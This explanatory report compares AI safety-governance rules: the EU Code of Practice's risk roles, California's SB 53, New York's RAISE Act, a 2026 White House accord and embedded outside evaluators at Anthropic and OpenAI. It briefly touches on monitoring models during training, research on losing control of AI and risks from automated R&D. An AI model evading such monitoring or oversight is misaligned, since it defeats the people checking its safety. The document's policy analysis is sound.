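No American or European law specifically requires an AI developer to have a head of Preparedness or to tell a regulator when the post is empty. The closest provision is in a European code of practice, which describes a safety executive who may not also run research, but companies can choose not to sign the code. American state laws mostly make developers publish how they reach safety decisions. The White House accord of September 2026 and the companies' pledges to admit outside evaluators are voluntary.

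Readers can compare these rules by asking whether each one requires a named person to be responsible for safety, whether that person must be independent of commercial managers, whether they can stop a release, what happens if the post is empty, and who enforces the rule.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which roughly means risks of large-scale harm to the public. The Act does not specify which safety posts providers should create, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to comply that includes such posts. Its lead drafters were independent experts appointed by the European Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

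A company that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Companies can also comply in other ways without signing, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Commitment 8 of that chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

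| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent council | Supervises how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives who also run research or products | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products | Assesses the risks and monitors how the company manages them |
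| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate |

The allocation in the table is the three lines of defence with a board committee above them. Every signatory must allocate the four responsibilities clearly. The Code presumes that this allocation is good enough, but a company with a different structure can still comply if it can justify that structure. The rules are easier for small and medium-sized companies, where a single director can do most of the oversight and the monitoring executive may have other jobs.

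The third row does not fit OpenAI's current organisation well. Mark Chen and Mia Glaese are both responsible for research, so neither could be the monitoring executive, and Saachi Jain, who reports to Glaese, may be too junior to count as executive management. OpenAI may have given the role to someone else, or may argue that its own arrangement works equally well. Anthropic would have the same difficulty if its monitoring executive were a chief science officer, the job Jared Kaplan held when he became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The Code supports part of Chen's case for keeping safety close to research, because it makes a head of research a natural owner of the risk, but it assigns the checking to someone else.

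The Code does not require full independence from commercial leadership. It bars the monitoring executive from being responsible for core business activities that could produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. That ban would not obviously cover a chief financial officer preparing a public share offering. The Code also lets the company decide who appoints the monitoring executive and sets their pay. It is more specific about resources, requiring the board and senior managers to ensure that people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI said it sometimes lacked computing power.

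#### Stopping a release under the Code

A signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify who decides this, so a chief executive could do so against the monitoring executive's advice.

The company must then justify the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation no longer true, how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. An honest account would presumably mention that the monitoring executive had objected, but Samwald and colleagues did not expressly require this.

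The developer normally sends the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The developer is therefore informing the AI Office of a launch, not asking for permission.

The Code has no rule about vacant posts. However, a signatory's safety framework must describe how the company has allocated responsibility for systemic risk, and the company must keep that description up to date and send the AI Office any update within five business days of approving it. If OpenAI had listed a head of Preparedness in such a framework, it would have had to report dividing the duties among research leaders, but it might not have had to report leaving the post vacant, because the description of the post would still have been accurate.

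#### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum fine is about 11 days' sales.

Departing from Commitment 8 does not in itself break the Act, though. A company breaks it by managing systemic risk badly. If a developer put its head of research in charge of monitoring, the Commission would probably have to argue that the resulting risk management was inadequate. That is harder than proving a case against an airline without a director of safety, where the FAA only has to show that the post is empty.

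### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

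The law does not require a safety officer, a veto or a separate reporting line. A developer could meet this part of the law by publishing a framework in which the head of product decides everything. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the European and Californian requirements in one template, which includes a part on defining responsibilities. Such a template saves a small developer a lot of work, but it also shows how easily a company can describe posts on paper.

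SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about ten minutes' revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt a large developer more than the penalty.

#### Protection for staff who report dangers

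SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority to address it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

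This could matter more for safety sign-off than the rules on frameworks. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack say their emails had no effect. If they had used such a channel, and the law had covered their concern, OpenAI's directors should have received it within about three months. Zico Kolter, who is entitled to whatever those directors regularly receive, should have received it too.

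SB 53's protection does not clearly extend to employees who report to outside evaluators, because evaluators are not on the list of people to whom an employee may report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if they are right, SB 53 would not clearly have protected those conversations. The European Code has a similar gap, since its list of signs of a healthy risk culture includes not retaliating against people who inform the authorities, but evaluators are not authorities.

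#### New York, Illinois and the auditors

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. It would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December in return for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

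The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In California, two bills introduced in 2025 addressed who the auditors should be. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, and the original version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. A register of auditors could help create the licensed profession that AI safety lacks. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures will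 pass the company even if those procedures are poor.

### Publishing a structure and having one

Suppose two developers are subject to a law like SB 53. The first publishes a framework that requires the head of safety to sign every release. The second publishes one that leaves the decision to the chief executive, who "may consider" safety advice. Both then release a model without the head of safety's signature. Only the first has broken the law, although the public faces the same risk from each.

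Penalising broken promises gives companies another reason to write vague frameworks, and a careful lawyer would advise the first company to make its next one vaguer. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 were already full of phrases like "may consider". A duty to have a separate signer would reverse the result, because the second company would be in breach before it released anything.

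Publication still has some value because it lets outsiders compare companies. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company can still remove a veto but has to disclose the change.

The European Code describes a structure and lets a company use a different one, but the company must then justify the alternative to a regulator that has access to its unredacted framework. The conditions that two attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring go further by requiring a board committee that can halt a release, but they bind only OpenAI.

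### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers that each company promised to put in place:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
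- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

The accord does not name a responsible executive, and the internal team could report to the head of research. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditors find. This might sometimes mean delaying a launch, but nothing in the four layers requires the company to fix the problems before launching. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so the other signatories may have more to do to keep this promise.

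Each company also chooses its own auditor. The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that publicly promised an audit and never arranged one might face a claim that it had misled its customers, but nobody is responsible for checking. The signatories conceded that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

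### Embedded evaluators

The companies have done the most to carry out the third layer, embedding outside evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI had promised before the accord. Dario Amodei made the pledge for Anthropic in September, and Sam Altman soon did the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and can observe a model during development instead of testing it just before release.

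Anthropic chose its first partner within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

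The companies' promises about publication then conflicted with their concern for trade secrets. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One source thought Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

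#### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

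Most evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, started on that level.

The evaluators also differ in how much they depend on Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators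 need, and its first example is that they should not own shares in the company. Accenture may do excellent work, but it has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic because it wants to sell Anthropic's products to its clients.

On 5 November, METR published two pieces of work that give the best idea so far of what deep access can achieve. It had started both before the embedded-evaluator pledge. One examined how fast Anthropic was developing its models, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the pace was about twice that of a year earlier. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

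Sam McCandlish, who now leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

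The other piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined a judgement on which sign-off can depend. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with the power to approve releases could have demanded an answer before the company went any further. METR could only publish its doubt, and did so 113 days after 15 July. If a major model appears every 110 days, a review that takes that long will usually come out after the next model.

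OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors followed in November. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop anything. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but the state employs those examiners, and its supervisors can issue orders.

Evaluators would also struggle to use such a power well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who helped lead the drafting of the European Code, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems get more complex.

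### The case for and against prescribing posts

A law could require every frontier developer to have a safety officer who is independent of research, products and sales. The best argument for such a law is that companies drop voluntary posts that become inconvenient. OpenAI had no head of Preparedness for ten months and may since have abolished the post. A law would also apply to competitors, so a company could not gain time by going without the officer. The officer could cite the law when arguing with the chief executive, as an airline dispatcher can cite aviation law.

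Even a voluntary standard might have some of this effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the European safety chapter could indicate the norms that frontier developers worldwide will be expected to follow. A company that ignored the chapter might then struggle to defend that choice after an accident.

Companies organise safety decisions in very different ways. A law designed for companies with one vice president for safety might lead Google DeepMind to replace its councils with a single person, who would be easier to pressure. The European Code avoids this problem by accepting alternatives, but a company can also use that freedom to defend a weak arrangement.

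Qualified people are scarce too. If the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues graded each needed an officer and a deputy, they would have 24 posts to fill. That would take 36 appointments a year if people stayed about eight months, as OpenAI's heads of Preparedness did, but only six if they stayed four years. Short tenures therefore cause much of the shortage, and a law that protected officers from dismissal might reduce it. The same few people are also in demand as evaluators, directors and government advisers.

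The most serious objection is that a company can fill a required post in name only. It could appoint someone agreeable, give them few staff and consult them only after decisions are made. Researchers who studied the Dodd-Frank Act's requirement that large American banks have chief risk officers could not attribute any reduction in risk to it.

That result is evidence against laws that require little more than the creation of a post. It is weaker evidence against a rule like the one for medicines, because even a Qualified Person in name only has to sign for each batch, and breaks the law by signing carelessly. None of the AI laws or agreements attaches a similar legal consequence to its safety posts.

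### Answers for each instrument

| Instrument | Must a named person be responsible? | Independent of commercial managers? | Can they stop a release? | If the post is empty | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Code of Practice | At least one monitoring executive, or an alternative the company can justify | Of research and products, but not explicitly of finance or sales | The Code gives them no such power | No specific rule | European Commission, through the AI Act |
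| California SB 53 | No; the company publishes its own governance practices | No | Only if the company's framework says so | No rule unless the framework has one | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| White House accord | No; an internal team and a board committee | Only the board committee and the outside auditor | Not stated; the committee must see that problems are fixed | No rule | Nobody |
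| Embedded-evaluator pledges | No; outside organisations | Varies; METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic pays Accenture | No | No rule | Nobody, beyond the contracts themselves |
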